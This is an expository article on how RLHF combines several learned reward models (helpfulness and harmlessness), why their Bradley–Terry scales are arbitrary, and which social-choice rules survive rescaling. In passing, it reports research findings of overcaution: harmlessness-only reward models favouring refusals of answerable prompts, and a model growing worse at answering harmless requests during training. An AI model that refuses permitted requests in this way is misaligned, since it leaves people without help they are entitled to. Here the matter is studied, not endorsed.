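# Combining several learned reward models in one policy when their scales are arbitrary

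## How several reward models train one policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Developers collect the judgements, fit a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model so that its replies get high predicted scores. The simplest version gives each reply one score. Many developers now use several, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and add them with weights. This assumes that a point of harmlessness is worth some known number of points of helpfulness, but developers can't get that number from the data behind the scores.

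### From comparisons to scores

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible reply y and answers by sampling a reply according to those probabilities. A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, r(x, y). It is usually also a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single score instead of text.

Developers rarely have correct scores to train a reward model on, so they use comparisons, in which an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could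 write the better one themselves.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring reply y to reply y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

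### From scores to a policy

The policy then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely. With no other restraint, this tends to push the policy towards replies that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference policy, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. The objective is to maximise

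average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over replies is from the reference policy's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a reply to the reference policy's, averaged over replies the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives in a few lines:

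ideal policy(y | x) = reference policy(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, take the probability that the reference policy gave the reply, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one (Z(x) does the rescaling). With β = 1, a reply that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of e, about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the same point is worth a factor of about 22,000. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out in Z(x) and leaves the policy unchanged. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution shows exactly what a given set of rewards favours. (Readers who go to Halpern and colleagues should note that their β is the inverse of this one, so that a larger value there means a weaker penalty.)

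The optimiser updates the policy using each reply's advantage. Group-relative training (GRPO), as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, samples several replies to one prompt. It computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely. Lambert lists the GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 models among the 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that have dropped the KL penalty from such updates.

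### Why developers use more than one reward

Many reward models score a response with a single number. Lambert lists the qualities that number has to combine, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length. Some of these conflict. For a 2022 study, the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons of helpfulness and of harmlessness as separate datasets. Wang and colleagues report that a reward model trained on only one of these datasets did worse than chance at predicting the judgements in the other.

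In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training 54 reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, starting from models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. A third learned from the helpfulness comparisons, a third from the harmlessness comparisons and a third from both. One test pairs an answer with a refusal on prompts that deserve an answer. The models trained only on harmlessness scored the answer higher in fewer than 6% of cases.

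The models trained on both datasets often did worse than the specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova took the test items that at least one specialist got right and counted how many the mixed model also got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is strict, because two specialists that disagree on every item will between them get every item right. The models were also small. In Anthropic's own experiments, which went up to 52 billion parameters, one reward model learned both aims well from the combined data, and larger models were less affected by changes in the mixture.

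A single reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can also work. The main advantage of separate reward models is that a developer can set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training them. In a mixed reward model, that balance depends on the choice and proportion of comparisons in the training data, so changing it means retraining the reward model.

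Some rewards also don't come from human comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that adds together rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic; learned rewards for helpfulness and safety; a reward for correct format; and the share of words in the intended language. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and receives only the matching learned reward, so no reply gets both learned scores, although both train the same model.

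Developers still run into this conflict. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a consistent pattern across repeated training runs, in which the model got better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones during reinforcement learning, and a later stage of training moved both results in the opposite direction. Beam's developers used the same judge for harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that the conflict comes from the aims themselves and that returning to a single reward would not remove it.

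### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine several rewards is to multiply each one by a weight and add the results:

R(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + wₙRₙ(x, y)

In general, no policy maximises every reward at once. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a weighted sum of the rewards the dominant practical workaround. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), what developers call "the reward" is already such a sum in many deployments. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses the typical form in an experiment that gives weight w to a helpfulness objective and 1 − w to a harmlessness objective, each based on its own Bradley–Terry reward model, and varies w to see how the trained model trades one against the other.

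The weights determine how much of one reward offsets the loss of one unit of another in the combined objective. If helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, a one-point gain in harmlessness offsets a one-point loss in helpfulness. The effect of this trade-off on the policy's behaviour depends on how large a point is on each reward model's scale.

The issue remains when rewards are added without weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that developers commonly add up their rewards and run GRPO on the total. In one of their tasks, where a model learns to call software tools, the reward for correct format is either 0 or 1 and the reward for a correct call runs from −3 to 3. Correctness can therefore move the total by six points and format by only one. That balance may be sensible, but it comes from the choice of ranges, not from an explicit weight.

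The range of a learned reward comes out of training, whereas someone chooses the range of a rule-based reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, reports that one reward model gave the preferred replies in three public datasets average scores of 17.06, 9.60 and −4.23. It warns against using these averages to rank the datasets, because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across them. The recipe also subtracts a penalty from the scores of over-long replies, but only when the raw score is positive. Adding a constant to every score would therefore change which replies are penalized, without changing any preference the reward model predicts.

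### Three replies and a reversal

The size of a point on each reward model's scale can greatly affect the result. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Reply A explains the chemistry in full, reply C gives little more than a short warning, and reply B falls in between. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness. Both give a score of zero to the same mediocre reference reply.

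| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights | Sum after doubling harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 2.3 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

With a weight of 1 on each reward, A ranks first. If the harmlessness model's scores were all doubled, C would rank first and A last of the three, even though the replies and their order by harmlessness score would be unchanged.

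The reversal carries over to the trained policy. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each reward contributes its own factor to the ideal policy. Helpfulness multiplies the odds of A over C by e³, about 20, and harmlessness divides them by e², about 7.4, so A is 2.7 times as likely as C. Doubling the harmlessness scores squares their factor, to about 55, and C becomes 2.7 times as likely as A. Counting only these three replies, A falls from about 54% to 20% and C rises from 20% to 54%, while B stays at 27%.

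Dropping the KL penalty does not help. If GRPO sampled these three replies as a group, A would get an advantage of 1.35 on the original scale and C would get −1.03. After the doubling, A would get −1.03 and C would get 1.35, so even the first update would favor C instead of A. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a factor that multiplies the whole sum, but not one that multiplies only one of the rewards in it.

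C scores three points lower than A on helpfulness and two points higher on harmlessness, so C scores higher overall once a point of harmlessness is worth more than 1.5 points of helpfulness. At exactly 1.5, A and C tie at 5.5 and B scores 5.3. No choice of positive weights gives B the highest score.

The relative scale of the rewards matters more when the penalty is weaker. With β = 0.1 and the original scores, A is about 22,000 times as likely as C, and the policy is almost entirely determined by the exchange rate those scores imply. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves more generally that if two sets of weights favour different replies, a policy trained on one set does strictly worse by the other once the penalty is weak enough.

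Doubling every harmlessness score has the same effect on the sum as doubling the harmlessness weight, so a weight of 0.5 has no definite meaning until the scores' scale is fixed. Comparisons don't provide the scale needed here, because the unit of a Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently annotators chose, not how much the choice mattered. The data therefore don't determine which reply should win.

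Many developers choose the weights roughly by trial and error, training several models with different weights and keeping the best. The trade-off between rewards then reflects the developer's judgment of the finished models rather than the annotators' comparisons. Liang and colleagues point out that the weights also need retuning for every new task. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often optimizes for the easier one regardless of the weights.

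Researchers have also proposed standardising each reward before adding, or measuring every reward from a reference answer or a threshold. Some proposals multiply gains instead of adding them, as in bargaining theory, or raise whichever reward is lowest. Others compute the curve of possible trade-offs and let people choose a point on it. Still others ask annotators about trade-offs directly, or discard the scores and keep only the rankings.

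## What preference data fix about a reward's zero and unit

The right proposal for a developer depends on what the comparisons leave undetermined. They leave the zero of a Bradley–Terry score arbitrary, separately for each prompt. But if annotators make mistakes in the way the model assumes, the comparisons do fix the score's unit, which is the size of the annotators' noise.

### A free zero for every prompt

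Take a reward model r and add to every score a quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the reply. The gap between two replies to the same prompt is then

(r(x, y) + C(x)) − (r(x, y′) + C(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two replies' rewards, so two reward models that differ only by a constant predict the same probabilities, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the same holds when annotators rank several replies.

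C(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward model could score all replies to cooking questions near 20 and all replies to legal questions near −5 without implying that the cooking replies are better. Statisticians usually set the zero by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two common choices, making the scores sum to zero or giving one chosen item a score of zero.

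Annotators could also compare replies to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton see no inherent advantage in the usual restriction to a single prompt (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024). Once a chain of comparisons links two prompts, C(x) must be the same for both, so enough cross-prompt comparisons would leave one free constant for the whole reward model. These comparisons would not link the zero of a helpfulness model to the zero of a harmlessness model.

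The offsets C₁(x) and C₂(x) don't affect a weighted sum. Adding C₁(x) to helpfulness and C₂(x) to harmlessness raises every reply's total for that prompt by the same amount, which cancels in the ideal policy and in GRPO's subtraction of the group mean. However, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any non-linear transformation of a reward is sensitive to C(x). Suppose one reply scores 1 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and another scores 2 on both. Multiplying the scores gives 3 and 4, so the second reply wins. Adding 2 to both helpfulness scores fits the preference data equally well, but the products become 9 and 8, so the first reply wins.

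### A unit made of noise

Doubling every score changes a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. A one-point gap, which predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, becomes a two-point gap, which predicts 88%. If annotators actually choose that reply 73% of the time, the doubled model is wrong, and the error will be detectable with enough data.

To see what the unit measures, write the noise into the formula. Let q be the quality of a reply, in any unit, and let s be the amount of noise in the annotators' judgements:

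P(y preferred to y′) = σ((q(x, y) − q(x, y′)) / s)

Comparisons determine the ratio of the quality gap to the noise scale s, but not the gap or s separately. The Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1, so the fitted reward is quality divided by the noise scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this choice of s as an assumption when it derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model.

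Sun and colleagues derive the same formula from a model of how annotators choose. Each annotator perceives the true value of a reply plus a personal error, and picks whichever reply looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry model. That distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so one point of reward is a little over half the standard deviation of an annotator's error in judging the gap between two replies.

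Suppose two teams compare the same pair of replies. The first works quickly and picks the better reply 73% of the time, so the fitted gap is 1. The second is more careful, with half the noise, and picks the better reply 88% of the time, so the fitted gap is 2, even though the difference in quality is the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to simulate worse annotators. Doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every gap, which lowers the share of correct labels from 90% to 75%.

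In the household chemicals example, doubling the harmlessness scores moved reply C from last of the three to first. A more careful harmlessness team would be enough to cause this, even if nobody changed their mind about which replies were safer or how much safety mattered.

Researchers who model consumers' choices have known about this problem for decades. SAS's documentation, *The BCHOICE Procedure*, citing a textbook by the economist Kenneth Train, explains that multiplying both the utilities and the noise by the same constant gives an equivalent model. The model's coefficients measure the effect of a product's features relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed that one group of shoppers can therefore appear more sensitive to price than another only because its members chose more consistently.

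Swait and Louviere assumed that both groups have the same preferences, estimated the ratio of their noise levels, and then tested whether the assumption fit. A developer could use this method to put rewards learned from two helpfulness teams on one scale, but not rewards learned from a helpfulness team and a harmlessness team, because those teams judge different things and the assumption of shared preferences doesn't hold.

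Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale parameter, which reflects the noise level, exists even though the data do not identify it, and that it matters when someone applies the model. Adding two fitted rewards is such an application, so the noise level cannot be treated as a mere convention.

The same ambiguity also arises when developers learn the weights from people's overall choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fits a weight for each reward and a temperature for how random the choices are. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the method requires the weights to sum to one. This fixes their overall size, but each weight still depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies.

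### What unlimited comparisons would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of a reward function different kinds of data can reveal, even in unlimited amounts. It covers agents that take many steps, with comparisons between whole sequences of actions. The table gives its results for the total reward of a complete sequence.

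| Data | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices, with logistic noise of a known size | An added constant |
| Choices without noise | An added constant and a positive multiple, and possibly more |
| Choices between lotteries over sequences | An added constant and a positive multiple |

Noisy choices reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. When an annotator errs more often on close calls, the error rate shows how close two sequences are, as well as which is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also requires infinite data, because each pair must be compared often enough to determine its exact choice probability. Their theorem assumes that the size of the noise is known. If it isn't, the reward can be multiplied by any positive constant and still fit the data.

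They add that an ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. The scale of a single reward is nearly harmless in this sense, because multiplying the reward by some number has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by it, and developers tune β anyway. But when two rewards share one β, no value of β can correct the ratio between their scales.

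### What else moves the unit

Real preference datasets are far from the infinite case. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. It compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, annotators compare each reply only once, so the data record a single choice for each pair rather than a percentage such as 73% or 88%. The reward model has to estimate how consistent annotators would have been from their choices on other pairs that it treats as similar, so the scale depends partly on how the network generalises.

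The scale can also grow without limit. Training minimises the loss −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred reply's score minus the other's. This loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always improves the fit, so no finite scale is best. A large network can easily rank every pair correctly when it sees each pair once. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that the best-fitting scores stay finite in the ideal case, because every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so some choices go each way.

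In practice, a penalty on large network weights or the decision to stop training keeps the scores finite. Developers usually choose when to stop based on accuracy. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models for two or three passes through a dataset. Two passes gave better accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, while three gave better results on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Either choice is reasonable, but an extra pass can also stretch the scores, which changes how much the reward counts in a weighted sum. Policy training can then change the scales again.

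Pooling annotators can also shrink the fitted gap between two replies. Suppose half the annotators are careful and choose the better reply 98% of the time, a gap of 4, while the other half choose at random, a gap of 0. Together they choose it 74% of the time, and the fitted gap is about 1.05, well below the average of 2. Annotators may also disagree about which reply is better. If 80% always choose a short answer and 20% always choose a long one, the fitted gap is 1.4 however much they care, because it measures only the size of the majority. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models that give each group of annotators its own scores, but note that these are notoriously hard to analyse.

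People can differ widely in how consistently they choose. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. One step of difference was worth 0.45 points for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive, which means they chose correctly about 61% and 94% of the time. The task differs from judging chatbot replies, but participants varied this much even though they all faced the same simple task with an objective answer. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses a similar argument, that much of the apparent variation in shoppers' tastes comes from some shoppers choosing more randomly than others.

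### Noise and importance

Even a perfectly measured noise unit may be the wrong unit for a trade-off. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two improvements to a reply. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Annotators would prefer the improved reply nearly 100% of the time in both cases. If they prefer it 99% of the time in each case, the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same gap of 4.6 points.

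The model can also exaggerate small differences between good replies. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider one reply that beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already good, a person would see little difference between the two replies. Training on the raw scores with a KL penalty of strength 1 still multiplies the odds of the second reply over the first by about 10.

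Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices between replies can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Their theorem treats each label as a correct report of which reply is better, so there are no errors to learn from. It therefore does not contradict the finding by Skalse and colleagues that noisy choices reveal the size of a gap. A Bradley–Terry score's information about the size of a difference comes entirely from the assumption about noise. To avoid relying on that assumption, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for each improvement.

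The best defence of Bradley–Terry scores is that noise often tracks strength of preference. People make more mistakes when two options are close, and in the tilted-bars experiment the pooled choices followed a logistic curve in the true difference. There is also some evidence from language data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of replies, to give larger score gaps to pairs on which the annotators agreed more. This raised RewardBench 2 scores by 3.0 percentage points over the standard method, and matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear helped less, with a gain of 0.6 points that could easily be chance.

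Information about annotator agreement therefore helps a reward model generalise. This makes it more plausible that a four-point gap in helpfulness is a bigger difference than a one-point gap. It does not show that a point of helpfulness is worth a point of harmlessness, because the experiment never compared the two. It also does not resolve the spelling example, because annotators agree almost completely in both cases.

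### Close calls and hidden differences

A further problem is that annotators may not notice what matters. Xing models the log odds of a choice (the quantity that the Bradley–Terry model equates with the score gap) as

log odds = default + attention × true reward gap

The true reward is the judgement the annotator would reach after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much of the difference in true reward between replies affects the annotator's decision. The default covers habits such as favouring the first reply or a familiar format.

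An even split between two replies can then mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model gives both a small gap. For example, if annotators notice a subtle dosage error in only some cases and prefer the correct reply 55% of the time, the fitted gap is 0.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the obvious spelling mistake.

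More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between the two explanations, because log odds of 1 could come from a true gap of 1 with full attention or a gap of 10 with a tenth of the attention. Xing proves that if the defaults are unknown, any set of true rewards can fit the observed choices. Even with the defaults at zero, any rewards that put each compared pair in the observed order can fit, given suitable levels of attention.

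Attention that is the same for every comparison only rescales the reward, as the careful team did, but attention that varies can make the fitted ranking wrong. In one of Xing's examples, the true order is A, then B, then C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see. The majority is correct for every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, with a score of about 1.1 against 1.0 for A and 0 for C. The model cannot fit all three percentages, and B's large win over C raises B's score.

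Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 chatbots. The part of the voting pattern that no single set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence for it (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce the excess. The result is good evidence that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit these votes exactly, but weak evidence that attention is the reason.

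Measurements besides the choice might help estimate how much better one option is than another. In the experiment with the tilted bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore revealed a little about the size of the difference, which a single choice revealed almost nothing about. Kaufmann and colleagues found no such benefit from response times in MultiPref, perhaps because its annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which obscured the time spent on the comparison.

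A weighted sum can misbalance the rewards when annotators notice differences in one quality more readily than in another. If they notice unhelpful replies more readily than subtly harmful ones, the gaps in the harmlessness reward come out too small, and equal weights give harmlessness less influence than the developer intended. If the harmful replies in the dataset are blatant and the differences in helpfulness are subtle, helpfulness gets too little influence instead. A developer can measure how consistently each team of annotators chose, but cannot tell from the choices alone which of these errors is present.

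## What can be combined under each kind of comparability

Welfare economists faced the same problem with people in place of reward models. A planner has to rank options using people's utilities, which have no common zero or unit. In 1970 Amartya Sen turned this problem into a test for ranking rules. A rule passes if it gives the same ranking after any change of scale that leaves the meaning of the utilities intact. A rule that fails depends on an arbitrary feature of the numbers.

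The test applies to reward models if we treat each reward as a person and the replies to one prompt as the options. In philosophy, *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* similarly takes up a theorem from this literature for concepts with several dimensions, such as democracy and biodiversity. The table lists the changes of scale that each kind of comparability permits. The last column lists the rules that pass the test under those changes and also meet further conditions, which differ from row to row.

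| What the scores mean | Permitted changes | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any increasing function, a different one for each reward | Follow one reward |
| Cardinal scales, no comparability | A separate shift and a separate positive multiple for each reward | Follow one reward |
| Unit comparability | A separate shift for each reward, one multiple for all | Weighted sum |
| Level comparability | One increasing function for all | Leximin (lowest score first) or leximax (highest score first) |
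| Unit and level comparability | One shift and one multiple for all | Sum, leximin and others |
| Ratio scales with a fixed zero | A separate positive multiple for each reward, no shift | Product of powers if all scores are positive, otherwise follow one reward |

On a cardinal scale, we can say that one gap is twice as large as another on that scale. Bradley–Terry rewards belong in the unit comparability row if we accept annotator noise as a common unit, and in the row above it otherwise. Their zeros are arbitrary, so level comparability needs a further anchor.

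### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

The first row is the setting of a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, gives Arrow's conditions in plain terms. For rewards they become:

- The rule ranks the replies whatever scores the reward models give.
- A reply that scores higher on every reward ranks higher (the Pareto principle).
- The ranking of two replies depends only on the scores of those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
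- No reward is a dictator, whose favoured reply always ranks higher whatever the other rewards are.

With at least three replies and only rankings to go on, no rule meets all four conditions. Sen argued that this happens because rankings carry too little information. Cardinal scales carry more, but Sen also showed that they don't help unless the scales are comparable in some way. The household chemicals example illustrates this with two rewards. Reply A scores 4 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and reply C scores 1 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness.

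1. By independence, the ranking of A and C depends on these four numbers alone.
2. A shift and a positive multiple can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. Subtracting 1 from helpfulness and dividing by 3 turns 4 and 1 into 1 and 0, and another choice turns them into 100 and 0. The size of the gap therefore cannot matter. All that survives is that A leads on helpfulness and C on harmlessness.
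3. The same is true of every pair in which one reply is more helpful and the other more harmless. The rule has to settle all these conflicts in the same way: the helpful reply always wins, the harmless reply always wins, or they always tie.
4. They cannot always tie. A reply scoring 5 and 2 beats A on both rewards, so it must rank above A. But it also conflicts with C, as A does, so both would tie with C and hence with each other.
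5. One reward therefore wins every conflict.

Step 3 assumes that the rule treats two pairs of replies alike if their scores are alike. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) proves that this follows from independence and a slightly stronger Pareto principle, under which a reply also ranks higher if it is better on one reward and no worse on the rest. For more than two rewards, *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) sketches a version of the argument that uses sets of equally ranked options.

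A weighted sum with fixed positive weights meets all four of Arrow's conditions but fails Sen's test, as the reversal between A and C showed.

### Sums and leximin

Under unit comparability, each reward has its own zero, but the size of a one-point gain in helpfulness can be compared with that of a one-point gain in harmlessness. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that adding up the scores is then the only rule that satisfies independence, the stronger Pareto principle and anonymity (it makes no difference which reward gave which score).

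The proof reduces the scores of two replies to the same list of numbers. Suppose one reply scores 4 and 1 and another scores 2 and 3. Anonymity allows us to sort each reply's scores from low to high, giving (1, 4) and (2, 3). We then subtract the smaller number in each position from both replies, which is a permitted shift. This leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are identical once sorted again, so the replies tie. The same steps show that any two replies with equal totals tie. If the totals differ, the Pareto principle ranks the reply with the larger total first.

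Anonymity is easier to justify for people than for rewards, since a developer has no duty to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as equals. Nebel also objects that swapping two people's scores presupposes that their levels of well-being are comparable, which unit comparability does not provide. If anonymity instead allows swaps of gains and losses, it needs only the Pareto principle to yield the sum, so it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

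A more recent result does not assume anonymity and starts from preference data. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider several types of user, each with a separate reward. They look for formulas that combine the rewards and rank the replies identically for every set of rewards that fits the data. Under mild technical conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant qualifies, which rules out both the minimum and the product.

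This result assumes that the noise level is known and equal for every type of user. Without that assumption, each reward would again have its own arbitrary scale factor, and a weighted sum of two or more rewards would also fail.

Under level comparability, a developer can tell whether a reply's helpfulness score is higher or lower than its harmlessness score, but not by how much. Suppose one reply scores 1 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 and 3. The second is one point better on helpfulness and six points worse on harmlessness. But applying the same increasing function to all the scores can make the gap between 1 and 2 arbitrarily large and shrink the gap between 3 and 9 to almost nothing. A rule for combining the rewards therefore cannot weigh the gain against the loss. It must always compare replies by their lower score or always by their higher score.

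Leximin ranks replies by their lowest score, breaks ties by the second lowest, and so on. Leximax does the same starting from the highest score. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that these are the only two rules possible under level comparability, given the conditions they used for the sum plus separability, which says that a reward that is the same for all the replies must not affect the ranking. They then use another axiom, which they say "requires no comments", to exclude leximax.

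In the household chemicals example, leximin picks B because its lower score is 2, while the lower scores of A and C are both 1. This choice depends on the two scales being comparable in level. If the harmlessness scores were four times as large, harmlessness would no longer be the lower score for any reply, so leximin would pick A, the most helpful and least safe of the three. The same change would push a weighted sum towards C.

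If gaps and levels are both comparable, the sum and leximin are both possible rules. Nebel cites a 1978 theorem by the economist Eric Maskin showing that only the sum remains possible if the rule must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the scores never overturns a strict ranking. Leximin is not continuous, because the slightest rise in the lowest score outweighs any loss elsewhere.

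### Products and the problem of negative scores

Rewards with a fixed zero can be multiplied even if each has its own unit. Suppose zero means "as good as the reference reply" on every reward. Doubling the helpfulness scores then doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The products for A, B and C are 4, 4.6 and 3, so B ranks first, and it still does if the harmlessness scores double.

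Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, show that for positive scores there is no other kind of continuous rule that satisfies the stronger Pareto principle. The general form is

helpfulness^a × harmlessness^b, with a and b positive

The exponents act as weights, and unlike the weights in a sum, they do not depend on the units, but someone still has to choose them. The theorem covers only the order of the replies, whereas training also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores. If the product itself is the reward, doubling it for every reply has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. Using the logarithm of the product as the reward avoids this, because doubling then only adds a constant, which cancels.

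d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that when rewards have separate units, sharing a zero whose location is unknown allows no more ways of combining them than having nothing in common. For example, multiplying one reward by 2 and another by 4, adding 1 to both, and then dividing by 2 and 4 again raises the first reward by 1/2 and the second by 1/4. Each of these steps is allowed when the units are separate and the common zero is unknown, so the rewards can still be shifted by different amounts.

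If a reply scores 0 on harmlessness, its product is 0 however helpful it is, so the product rule ranks all such replies equally, useful or not. Weymark and Tsui prove that once zeros are possible, no continuous rule both satisfies the stronger Pareto principle and keeps the same ranking when each reward is rescaled separately. Negative scores cause a worse problem, because the product rule ranks a reply scoring −2 and −3 above one scoring 2 and 2. If scores can have either sign, the only continuous rules that meet the rescaling condition and Arrow's weaker Pareto principle rank replies by a single reward.

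The original proof is long, but *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter one that is easy to follow for two rewards. Rescaling each reward can turn any pair of scores with positive helpfulness and negative harmlessness into any other pair with those signs. All replies with such scores must therefore compare in the same way with the origin, the point where both scores are zero. Replies with the signs reversed must also all compare with the origin in the same way as one another.

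Suppose both of these groups are worse than the origin. Then a reply at (0, −1) is also worse than the origin, because it scores lower on both rewards than (0.5, −0.5). By continuity, (0, −1) is also worse than some point (−δ, 0) very close to the origin, which is worse than some point (0, −ε) even closer. Multiplying harmlessness by ε moves (0, −1) to (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) where it is, so (0, −ε) must be worse than (−δ, 0), which is a contradiction. A mirrored argument shows that the two groups cannot both be better than the origin. The sign of one reward therefore decides whether a reply is better than the origin, and the rest of the proof shows that the same reward decides every comparison.

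A developer who multiplies the gains in several learned rewards over a reference reply needs a separate rule for replies worse than the reference.

### Giving up independence, or adding data

A developer can avoid the dictatorship result by computing the scale from the available replies. For example, the developer can rescale helpfulness so that the lowest score among those replies is 0 and the highest is 1, do the same for harmlessness, and add the two. Shifting either reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the result, so the rule passes Sen's test in full, and it has no dictator. But it violates independence, because the ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies are available.

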